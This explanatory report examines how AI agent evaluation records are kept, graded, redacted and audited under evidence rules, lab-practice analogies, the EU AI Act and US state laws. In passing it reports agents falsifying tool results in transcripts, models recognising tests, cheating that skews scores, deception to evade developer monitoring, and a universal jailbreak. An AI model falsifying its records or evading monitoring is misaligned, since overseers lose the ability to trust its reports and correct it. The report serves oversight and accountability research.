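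The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, points out that courts demand much less proof of authenticity than of reliability. A certificate can satisfy the authenticity requirement, but the other side can still object that the information in the record is unreliable. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs this distinction by referring to an "accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses this criticism.

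Evidence rules require an expert who relies on an AI system to show that it is reliable. They are less clear about a technician who prints out the system's answer without knowing how it works. No evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, an example given in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

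The committee proposed Rule 707 to close the gap by holding such output to the standards for expert testimony. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance that draft and rewrote the rule to cover only AI. The new draft would require notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system works.

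Rule 707 is still a draft. The advisory committee's parent body sent it back for further study in June, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that judicial officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project.

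If the judiciary ever adopts the draft, it will probably matter more for a model judge's verdicts than for transcripts. A verdict that a run broke the rules is closer to an expert's opinion, while a transcript offered to show what the agent did is a record of events. Courts following the draft's notes would consider what records the AI system keeps, what is deleted, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators had access to it. An evaluator who has kept the model judge's prompts, raw answers and human-labelled runs could answer most of these questions.

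The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which it is holding in reserve. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would need evidence, and the other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft's definition of generative AI includes systems that create synthetic text, so the rule might apply to the tool results that OpenAI's agents falsified. METR's findings would be strong grounds for challenging the 96 transcripts in which it found false results. But a lawyer could not challenge run 137 just by pointing out that agents sometimes falsify their records, because the draft requires evidence about the particular item.

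### Laboratories that test their clients' products

A company that wants to sell a chemical product often tests it in-house or pays a laboratory to test it, so regulators must judge safety from records they did not make. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted rules on good laboratory practice in 1978, after inspectors found serious faults in animal studies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has similar rules for chemicals, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989).

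The EPA's rules define raw data as the original records that someone would need to reconstruct and evaluate a study's report. For the office evaluation, these would include the transcripts, the sandbox states and the judge's answers before parsing. The rules also require the laboratory to keep its protocols and any correspondence about how to interpret the results. In the office evaluation, this correspondence would include the engineers' discussion of whether opening a file that contains a password counts as a violation. Few evaluators would think to archive such correspondence, and a harness does not capture it.

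*Reporting of study results*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires laboratories to store records in an indexed archive that only authorised people may enter, with a named person in charge. If the laboratory goes out of business, its records go to the company that commissioned the study, and the EPA must receive written notice. An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator could put a similar term in the contract, but an independent archive would be a better destination, because sending the only copy to the developer would remove the outside check.

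Each laboratory also needs a quality assurance unit, whose members must be entirely separate from the people running the study they check. The unit inspects the work in progress and confirms that the final report matches the raw data. It also keeps a master schedule of every study at the laboratory, with its starting date and current status. If a company ran five batches and reported only the clean one, the schedule would still list the other four.

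However, the rules do not cover basic exploratory studies that test whether a substance or method is useful. An AI developer under similar rules could afterward call its four bad batches exploratory, and some of them might really have been. To prevent this, the developer would have to label each batch as exploratory or final before running it.

EPA inspectors may enter a laboratory and copy its records, but they can't routinely see the quality assurance unit's findings. This exception may encourage frank criticism inside the laboratory. It would suit an AI audit less well, because an auditor needs to know which faults the developer had already discovered.

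If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the EPA will not accept its data as evidence that a chemical is safe. When a study breaks the rules in other ways, the EPA may reject it as evidence of safety but still use it as evidence of harm. The same approach would make sense for agents. If the office company refused to hand over its eight unfinished runs, a regulator could reasonably give no weight to the 192 clean ones. But if one of the 192 contained a real violation, it would still count as evidence of harm despite the missing runs.

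### Where the laboratory comparison fails

Good laboratory practice ensures that a laboratory followed its protocol and kept the evidence, but not that the protocol was good. Toxicologists can use test methods that regulators have accepted for years, while agent evaluators are still working out how to tell whether a model has recognised a test or how large a budget it needs to show its full ability. The office company could satisfy every record-keeping rule and still use a judge that misses half of all violations. The rules on equipment help somewhat, since a laboratory must calibrate its instruments and keep the calibration records. The equivalent for a model judge is a set of human-labelled runs, but each developer currently chooses its own set and pass mark.

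Many testing laboratories also hold accreditation, which means that an outside body has examined their competence at particular methods. This requires settled methods, and agent evaluation has few, so a certificate today could show that an evaluator stores its records carefully but would be much weaker evidence that its results are right.

A laboratory must have its test substance checked for identity, strength, purity and stability, and it may discard a fragile sample once the sample is too degraded to evaluate. An exact copy of a model's weights will be just as good in ten years, but an outside evaluator who tests a hosted model usually has no copy and can't check the identity of what it tested. The product also includes a system prompt, tools and safeguards. The developer may change any of these the week after the test, which would make it a different product from the one tested.

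### Corrections that leave the original visible

Laboratories may correct a final report only through a signed and dated amendment that identifies the change and gives the reason. The FDA's rules on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) apply a similar principle to data. They require secure, time-stamped audit trails that automatically record each time an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry.

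Under Part 11, "audit trail" has a narrow meaning: the history of what people did to the records. In discussions of AI agents, people often use the term for the log of an agent's actions. The office company needs both kinds of record. The transcript shows what the agent did in run 137, and the audit trail shows that an engineer later changed the grade from a violation to a pass.

This principle applies to agent evaluations almost unchanged, because it doesn't depend on a settled test method. The main adjustment is to the list of operators that the software must track. In a laboratory these are mostly staff, but in an evaluation they also include judges, cleaning scripts and search programs that edit or label thousands of records at once.

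### Could a stranger follow the file?

In its standard AS 1215, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, sets a useful test of whether a record is complete. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work must be able to understand from the file what the audit team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

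The standard applies to the auditor's own file, not to the company's accounts, so it most closely fits outside evaluators such as METR. Developers can apply the same test to their evaluation records. Suppose the office company gives its file to an experienced evaluator who has never dealt with the company. The file is complete only if that person can learn from it, without asking the engineer, why run 137 passed, who decided that, what happened to the eight unfinished runs, and how the company got from 192 clean runs to "fewer than 2%".

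AS 1215 also requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter. In the office evaluation, that would include the judge's original verdict on run 137. After the deadline for assembling the file, auditors may add documents but not remove any, and they must record the date, the author and the reason for each addition.

The test works less well when experts disagree about the method. Accountants share training and accounting standards, so an experienced outsider can usually see how the team reached a conclusion and judge whether it was right. Agent evaluations can lack such shared standards. For example, METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating. An outsider with complete records could reproduce every version of the figure and still not know which one to use in a safety case.

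Financial auditors can also check a company's accounts against outside evidence, for example by asking its bank to confirm a balance. An evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers may have no such source.

### How long to keep the records

The minimum periods in these fields vary widely:

| Rules | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| EPA laboratory rules, for tests that the agency has ordered or negotiated | 10 years after the order takes effect or the EPA publishes the agreement |
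| EPA laboratory rules, for tests submitted with notices about new chemicals | 5 years after submission |
| FDA laboratory rules | The shorter of 2 years after approval and 5 years after submission; 2 years after the study ends if nobody submits it |
| FDA electronic records rules | The audit trail lasts at least as long as the record it describes |
| PCAOB audit standard | 7 years after the auditor releases the report |

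Most of these periods start with a decision or a submission rather than when the record is created. This makes sense because people tend to dispute a test only after someone has relied on it. None of the numbers transfers directly to agents, because a financial audit covers one period's accounts, while a developer may rely on the same safety claim for as long as it sells the agent. If the office company kept its records for five years after the test but sold the agent for six, it could delete the evidence while customers were still using the agent. The period should therefore start when the company stops relying on the claim and last long enough for harm to come to light and any lawsuit to finish.

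Files also have to stay readable until the retention period ends. Guttman and colleagues warn that solid-state drives can start losing data after less than a year without power, while tape lasts about 20 years. They recommend saving the version of a file with the most data and, if its format is proprietary, a second copy in an open format. The office company should therefore keep the software that opens its logs along with the logs. It also needs to keep the key to anything it has encrypted, and to get the model provider to promise in writing to keep the key to any encrypted reasoning traces for just as long.

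## What do AI laws and codes oblige developers to keep?

AI laws mostly cover published summaries, technical documentation and the logs of products in use. Chemical laboratories must keep the raw data behind a safety study for years, but no AI law sets an equally clear rule for developers about the raw data from agent evaluations.

### Operating logs under the EU AI Act

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applications, and Annex I lists laws on regulated products that may contain AI, such as toys and medical devices. The invented office agent probably falls outside both lists. But suppose the same company sells a second agent that ranks job applicants, and tests it in another 200 runs.

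The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These logs must help people recognise when a system has become risky or changed substantially, and monitor it once it is on the market. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

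Article 12 lists specific contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The company that sells the job-ranking agent has to work out for itself which tool calls and results to log.

Article 12 concerns the events that a system records in operation. It does not mention judges, rubrics or abandoned runs, although people sometimes treat it as a rule about evaluation records. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, for example, links it to two sensible engineering practices, experiment tracking and tracing a model back to its training data.

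Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a software guide, mistakenly gives a ten-year retention period for the logs of high-risk systems. That period comes from Article 18, which covers documentation.

A finished product will write its usual logs during a test if the company leaves logging on. These logs could help an auditor, but they would not include the grades or the list of planned runs. If the company tested the agent in January and released it in September, a six-month retention period for the test logs would end before the first customer used the agent.

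### Signed test reports and undefined test logs

The AI Act's main rules on test records are in Article 11, which requires technical documentation for each high-risk system, and Annex IV, which lists its contents. The list includes the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, the test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

*Article 18* of the EU AI Act requires the provider to keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The requirement also covers other documents, including those on the provider's quality management system and any decisions by the outside bodies that certify products (activeMind.legal, *Article 18*). National authorities must be able to obtain all of these documents throughout the ten years.

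If the company released its job-ranking agent on 1 March 2028, it would have to keep the test documentation until 1 March 2038. It could delete the log of an April 2028 customer session in October 2028, unless the system's purpose or another law required it to be kept longer.

The term "test logs" in Annex IV is the strongest basis in the Act for requiring transcripts, but the Act does not define it. Read broadly, it would require the company to keep the transcripts of all 200 runs, though a table showing whether each run passed or failed might satisfy a narrow reading. The broad reading better fits the purpose of the documentation, which authorities have to use to assess whether the system complies with the Act. But a company that kept only the table could still argue that it had kept a log of its tests.

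A signature identifies who took responsibility for the report, but it is no protection against earlier changes to the transcripts.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, described in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Guidance written before the change may give the old dates.

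The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26, but they may reduce what some companies have to document. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way. The European Commission must write a form for this, and how the form treats test logs could matter a great deal to auditors. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where it will limit duties for AI in regulated products because other EU law already gives equivalent protection. Those limits could affect Articles 12, 18 and 19.

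### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and may run inside many products. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and the article on fines for model providers began to apply a year later. Developers of the models behind most AI agents therefore already have documentation duties, even when the agents are not high-risk.

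Article 53 and Annex XI of the EU AI Act require a provider to document how it tested the model and what it found. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including the results, criteria and metrics. Article 55 requires providers of these models to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A provider could describe its test runs thoroughly without keeping any complete transcripts.

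A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of this documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This ten-year rule does not apply to a provider based in the EU, which needs no representative, and Article 53 sets no period for keeping old documentation.

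The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills much of this gap for companies that choose to sign it. Under Article 55, a company may rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties for systemic-risk models until a harmonised European standard replaces it. A company that follows neither the Code nor such a standard must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

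Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter agree to document their evaluations, results and safeguards in detail, and to keep these records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They also agree to keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessments, and to keep the information they gather on serious incidents for at least five years after documenting it or after the incident, whichever is later.

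The Code comes closest to an express requirement for transcripts. A signatory must send a report on each systemic-risk model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each relevant evaluation, the report must explain how the developer scored the runs and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, such as trajectories (transcripts). The report must also include any trajectory that materially affects how people understand a risk.

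Five samples will not show much of a large evaluation. If the 200 office runs belonged to an evaluation under the Code, a random sample of five would have a 2.5% chance of including run 137 and about a 19% chance of including at least one of the eight unfinished runs. The second chance would fall to zero if the developer sampled only completed runs. The developer would have to decide whether the disputed grade made run 137 important enough to send as well.

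The AI Office may ask for more samples later, so developers have good reason to keep all the transcripts. But the ten-year period applies to the documentation, and the Code does not expressly extend it to every transcript that those samples might come from.

### New York repealed its replication duty

New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), usually called the RAISE Act, would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results used to assess a frontier model, meaning one trained with very large amounts of computing power. The record would have needed enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and developers would have had to keep it for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

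The final law does not include that duty to retain replicable test information. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. In her memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which repealed and replaced the original article. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

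The surviving requirements are much narrower. A large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. This covers redacted text about a test, but not the transcripts behind it.

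The repealed duty concerned the testing procedure, so a developer could have met it by keeping the tasks, harness, settings, rubric and results while discarding the transcripts. An outsider could then have repeated the 200 office runs but could not have checked the disputed grade in run 137. The 2025 bill gave state officials access to a developer's safety protocol on request but gave nobody an express right to see the test information.

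New York's new AI office may adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. This could let it require more detail about evaluations, but the law does not expressly mention a power to set how long developers must keep raw test records.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York largely copied it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a framework and summaries of their assessments, and keep any information they redact for five years. Neither law gives outside auditors a right to inspect evaluation records. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they decide what those parties see.

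Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. This gives developers an indirect reason to keep transcripts. If someone later challenged a company's statement that its tests had found no sign of a model evading control, the records would be the company's best evidence that it had good grounds.

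Incident reporting rules are another reason to record a test's purpose. A "critical safety incident" can include a model using deception to get around its developer's monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. A developer relying on that exception may have to show what the test was for, and a plan written before the first run would be much more convincing than an explanation written afterwards. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours.

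Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as having no equivalent in California or New York. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

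Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks, published reports and truthful statements. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for this check, including unredacted versions of what it has published. If the developer's framework promises to test for a dangerous ability before release, the auditor could reasonably ask for the transcripts of that test.

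The auditor would have a right to see all necessary materials, but SB 315 has no general requirement that the developer keep test transcripts until the audit. For example, a developer might test a model in February 2028, delete the transcripts after 30 days and meet its auditor in November. The audit report must describe the information reviewed, so the auditor could at least disclose that the transcripts were missing.

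SB 315 also lets a developer bar the auditor from copying or keeping materials, restrict note-taking, and require the auditor to work on its premises. These limits can protect dangerous or secret information, but they make it hard for the auditor to build a file that another experienced auditor could follow, as US rules require for financial audits. SB 315 calls for generally accepted auditing standards, so auditors may have to negotiate how much evidence their files can contain.

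The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. This period cannot end while people are still using the model, whereas the EU's, which is ten years from release, can. The requirement covers the auditor's report but not the evidence the auditor examined.

Enforcement is another weakness, because neither New York nor Illinois expressly lists a failure to keep records among the violations it penalizes. Penalties in both states reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They cover failures such as not publishing a compliant document, making a false statement or breaking the company's own framework. Illinois also penalizes failing to have an audit.

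### Investigations and lawsuits

Developers may have to keep far more once a dispute begins. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

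A request for documents about safety incidents could easily cover evaluation transcripts, because Anthropic and OpenAI used transcripts to investigate their incidents. In its standard demands, the FTC tells companies to suspend routine deletion of relevant documents while an investigation continues. Under federal criminal law, anyone who knowingly destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison, even if they destroy them before the investigation formally opens.

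In private lawsuits, a company's duty to preserve evidence usually begins when it can reasonably expect litigation, which may be well before anyone sues. If the office agent opened a customer's real payroll folder and the customer threatened to sue, the company would have to stop automatically deleting anything likely to be relevant. That would probably include the session's operating log, the transcripts and raw judge answers from earlier evaluations, and the engineers' messages about run 137. If the dispute depended on how the model would have behaved with different instructions, the model's weights could be relevant too.

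Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a company fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information that it should have kept, and the lost information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures to repair that harm. The court may tell a jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the company, or decide the whole case against the company, only if the company intended to deprive the other side of the information.

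If the company lost its transcript of run 137, it could replace the transcript with a copy from the model server or an outside archive, but not by repeating the test.

Courts can also override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI's continuing obligation ended in September 2025. The order covered customers' conversations, not evaluation data.

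Preservation duties are broad, but an evaluator can't rely on them to create good records because they cover only evidence that exists when the duty begins. For example, they don't help if the harness never saved the tool inputs. The duty also normally ends with the dispute, even if the developer still relies on the evaluation in a safety case.

An FTC settlement could impose a longer duty, but only on the company that agreed to it. Such settlements often require a company to create specified records for many years and to keep each one for five years. The FTC could use one to require complete evaluation records.

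### Draft standards and NIST guidance

Technical standards could settle some of what the laws leave open. In the EU, CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes prEN 18286, an October 2025 draft standard on quality management. The draft turns Article 17 of the AI Act into documentation and evidence requirements that an organisation can implement and audit. If the EU adopts the standard and cites it in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. But the standard's reach would be limited, because Article 17 applies only to providers of high-risk systems.

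International standards bodies also circulated a draft on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025. A common event format could make operating logs much easier to compare, though it would help little with grading records.

In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and testing tools. In January 2026, it published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Both documents are voluntary, and neither specifies how long companies should keep transcripts.

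### No express duty to keep the full record

The table below compares the duties. Its last column gives the closest that each one comes to requiring a full evaluation record.

| Law or code | What to keep | Minimum period | Applies from | Closest to a full evaluation record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Operating logs of high-risk systems | 6 months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | None; the logs concern operation |
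| EU AI Act, Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | 10 years after release | The same dates | Undefined "test logs"; signed test reports |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 to 55, Annex XI | Documentation of general-purpose models | 10 years after release, for the EU representative of a non-EU provider | 2 August 2025 | Description of evaluations and results |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Documentation of systemic-risk models | 10 years after release; 5 years for serious incidents | 2 August 2025, for signatories | At least five samples per evaluation; explanation of scoring |
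| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | 1 January 2026 | Summaries of assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | 1 January 2027 | Summaries of assessments |
| Illinois SB 315 | Redacted information; full audit report | 5 years; deployment plus 5 years for the report | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Auditor's access to necessary materials |
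| US preservation duties | Existing evidence relevant to a dispute | Normally until the dispute ends | When a company can reasonably expect a dispute | Any surviving record that is relevant |

None of these laws or codes expressly requires a developer to keep the full transcript of every evaluation run, to keep the judge's prompts, raw answers and votes, or to use storage that would reveal later changes. A regulator could read "test logs" in Annex IV broadly to include transcripts and perhaps some grading records, but this would apply only to high-risk systems, and not before December 2027.

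Developers can commit to stricter record-keeping than the laws require. All three US state laws require a large frontier developer to comply with its own published framework, and each state can seek penalties if it does not. If a framework promised to keep every transcript, judge record and planned-run list for as long as the company relied on the result, plus five years, breaking that promise could lead to a fine. The same laws let the company revise its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so it could withdraw the promise for future tests.

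## How can outsiders check records that cannot be published?

A developer may have good reasons not to publish its transcripts. It may also have good reasons to delete some, and an auditor could not check those.

### Reasons to withhold or delete

The transcripts that best support a claim about dangerous abilities are often the most dangerous to publish. UK AISI's record of the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, for example, would show anyone how to repeat it. A developer can repair a safeguard and then publish the attack, as software companies do with security flaws. But a working method for making a pathogen stays dangerous indefinitely, and a single reader who misused it could cause serious harm.

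Protecting trade secrets may make AI development safer as well as serve a company's commercial interests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. If AI is already advancing too fast for anyone to control, publishing one company's methods would help its rivals go faster. But a company that cared only about profit would make many of the same redactions, so readers can't infer a company's motive from its redactions.

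Personal data often comes from people who never agreed to take part in a test. Most evaluations use invented people, but an agent that reaches the real internet can copy real people's names, messages and passwords into its transcript. Publishing that transcript would expose those people again, and keeping it prolongs the risk to them.

Publication can also ruin the test. A transcript usually contains the task and, if the agent succeeded, a solution. Later models that train on it may succeed from memory, so evaluators could no longer compare them fairly with older models. Publishing transcripts of alignment tests could do more lasting damage, because models might learn what such tests look like in general.

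Finally, thieves may target the archive. It holds dangerous methods, trade secrets and private data in one place, and every copy given to an auditor is another target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but considers both near-misses.

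If a transcript contains dangerous content, trade secrets or benchmark questions that could leak, a developer can limit who reads it without deleting it. Privacy and the risk of theft are better reasons for deletion, because nobody can expose or steal a record that no longer exists.

### Withheld examples changed METR's view of monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. It uses eight claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models is low. One claim is that Anthropic would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment, and an appendix describes how the company monitors internal use of its models.

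Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the report's internal version for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

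Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason matters because a model's limited ability offers no protection once the developer releases a more capable one, while good monitoring might still help.

The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they could not check its examples against the underlying transcripts. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any of their conclusions during the company's review.

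### The November redactions

METR's next assessment involved much deeper access and much heavier redaction. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and saw scores for unreleased models, training metrics, computing figures and forecasts for a future model. The public had to judge a risk from evidence that only a few outsiders had seen. Agent evaluations raise the same problem, although this assessment was not one.

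METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3x or 3x. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

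METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main public evidence is Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment that the redacted evidence supports a figure near two.

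Trusting METR's honesty is not enough here, because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team did not fully agree, and the redactions make it hard for readers to find out why.

Brinsa also describes how a public statement can be accurate and still leave out something important. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From other figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

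In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic described its own estimate as "less than two", and only someone with the private version could have seen how close to two it was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

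Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, according to Brinsa, who cites an Associated Press article.

A UK parliamentary committee then asked for the unredacted report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backed a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Legislators could read such a document in confidence and question the company about it, but they would need expert help to interpret the measurements. They would also have to decide how much to publish, so their access alone would not let other scientists check METR's reasoning.

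### What a redaction notice can reveal

METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a much more reassuring notice stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions. Readers can tell from the two notices that they can check the findings of the four-company report more fully than those of the November assessment.

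A notice about redactions doesn't cover evidence that a developer left out from the start. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 risk report. But the report relied substantially on internal evaluations, monitoring and a staff survey that were not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

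METR (2026) agreed with the February report that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative. A reader who saw only the survey's totals would have had trouble noticing this. A redaction notice should therefore list the unpublished evidence behind each claim, even if no passage in the report is blacked out.

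For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In October it announced that, for future work, it would give up its veto over publication and limit redactions to preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reports that six METR researchers would get company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly equal to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have.

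These terms give Anthropic less freedom to remove an embarrassing finding, but they may not have made the November evidence public. Estimates of algorithmic progress, for example, might fall under the category for model architectures.

Anthropic also requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company, but they can still face other pressures. During the November assessment, one METR team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

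### Trusted auditors or public evidence?

Brundage and colleagues propose relying on auditors because most of the evidence will never be public. Their four assurance levels range from time-limited audits of specific systems to continuous verification that could withstand attempts at deception. They recommend the first level as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

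In the office evaluation, the levels might give an auditor the following access:

| Level | What the auditor might see | What would still rest on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test report, selected transcripts and answers from staff | That the selected transcripts are typical |
| 2 | All 200 run records, the grading records and internal messages about the release | That no other batches existed |
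| 3 | New records as they arrive, along with server usage records | That the company's logging systems are accurate |
| 4 | Records from equipment that the auditor controls or has independently checked | Very little about the test itself |

The table is illustrative and does not reproduce the paper's requirements. It shows that a statement such as "an independent auditor checked the evaluation" means little unless it specifies the auditor's level of access.

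*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk about verification, because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape control. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, therefore thinks outsiders should investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

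Under Cotra's proposal, readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant. They could also judge whether the evaluators were competent and whether they were too friendly to the company. Rival developers could copy safety methods that worked, which is hard to arrange privately for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less than company staff from faster development, could help set standards.

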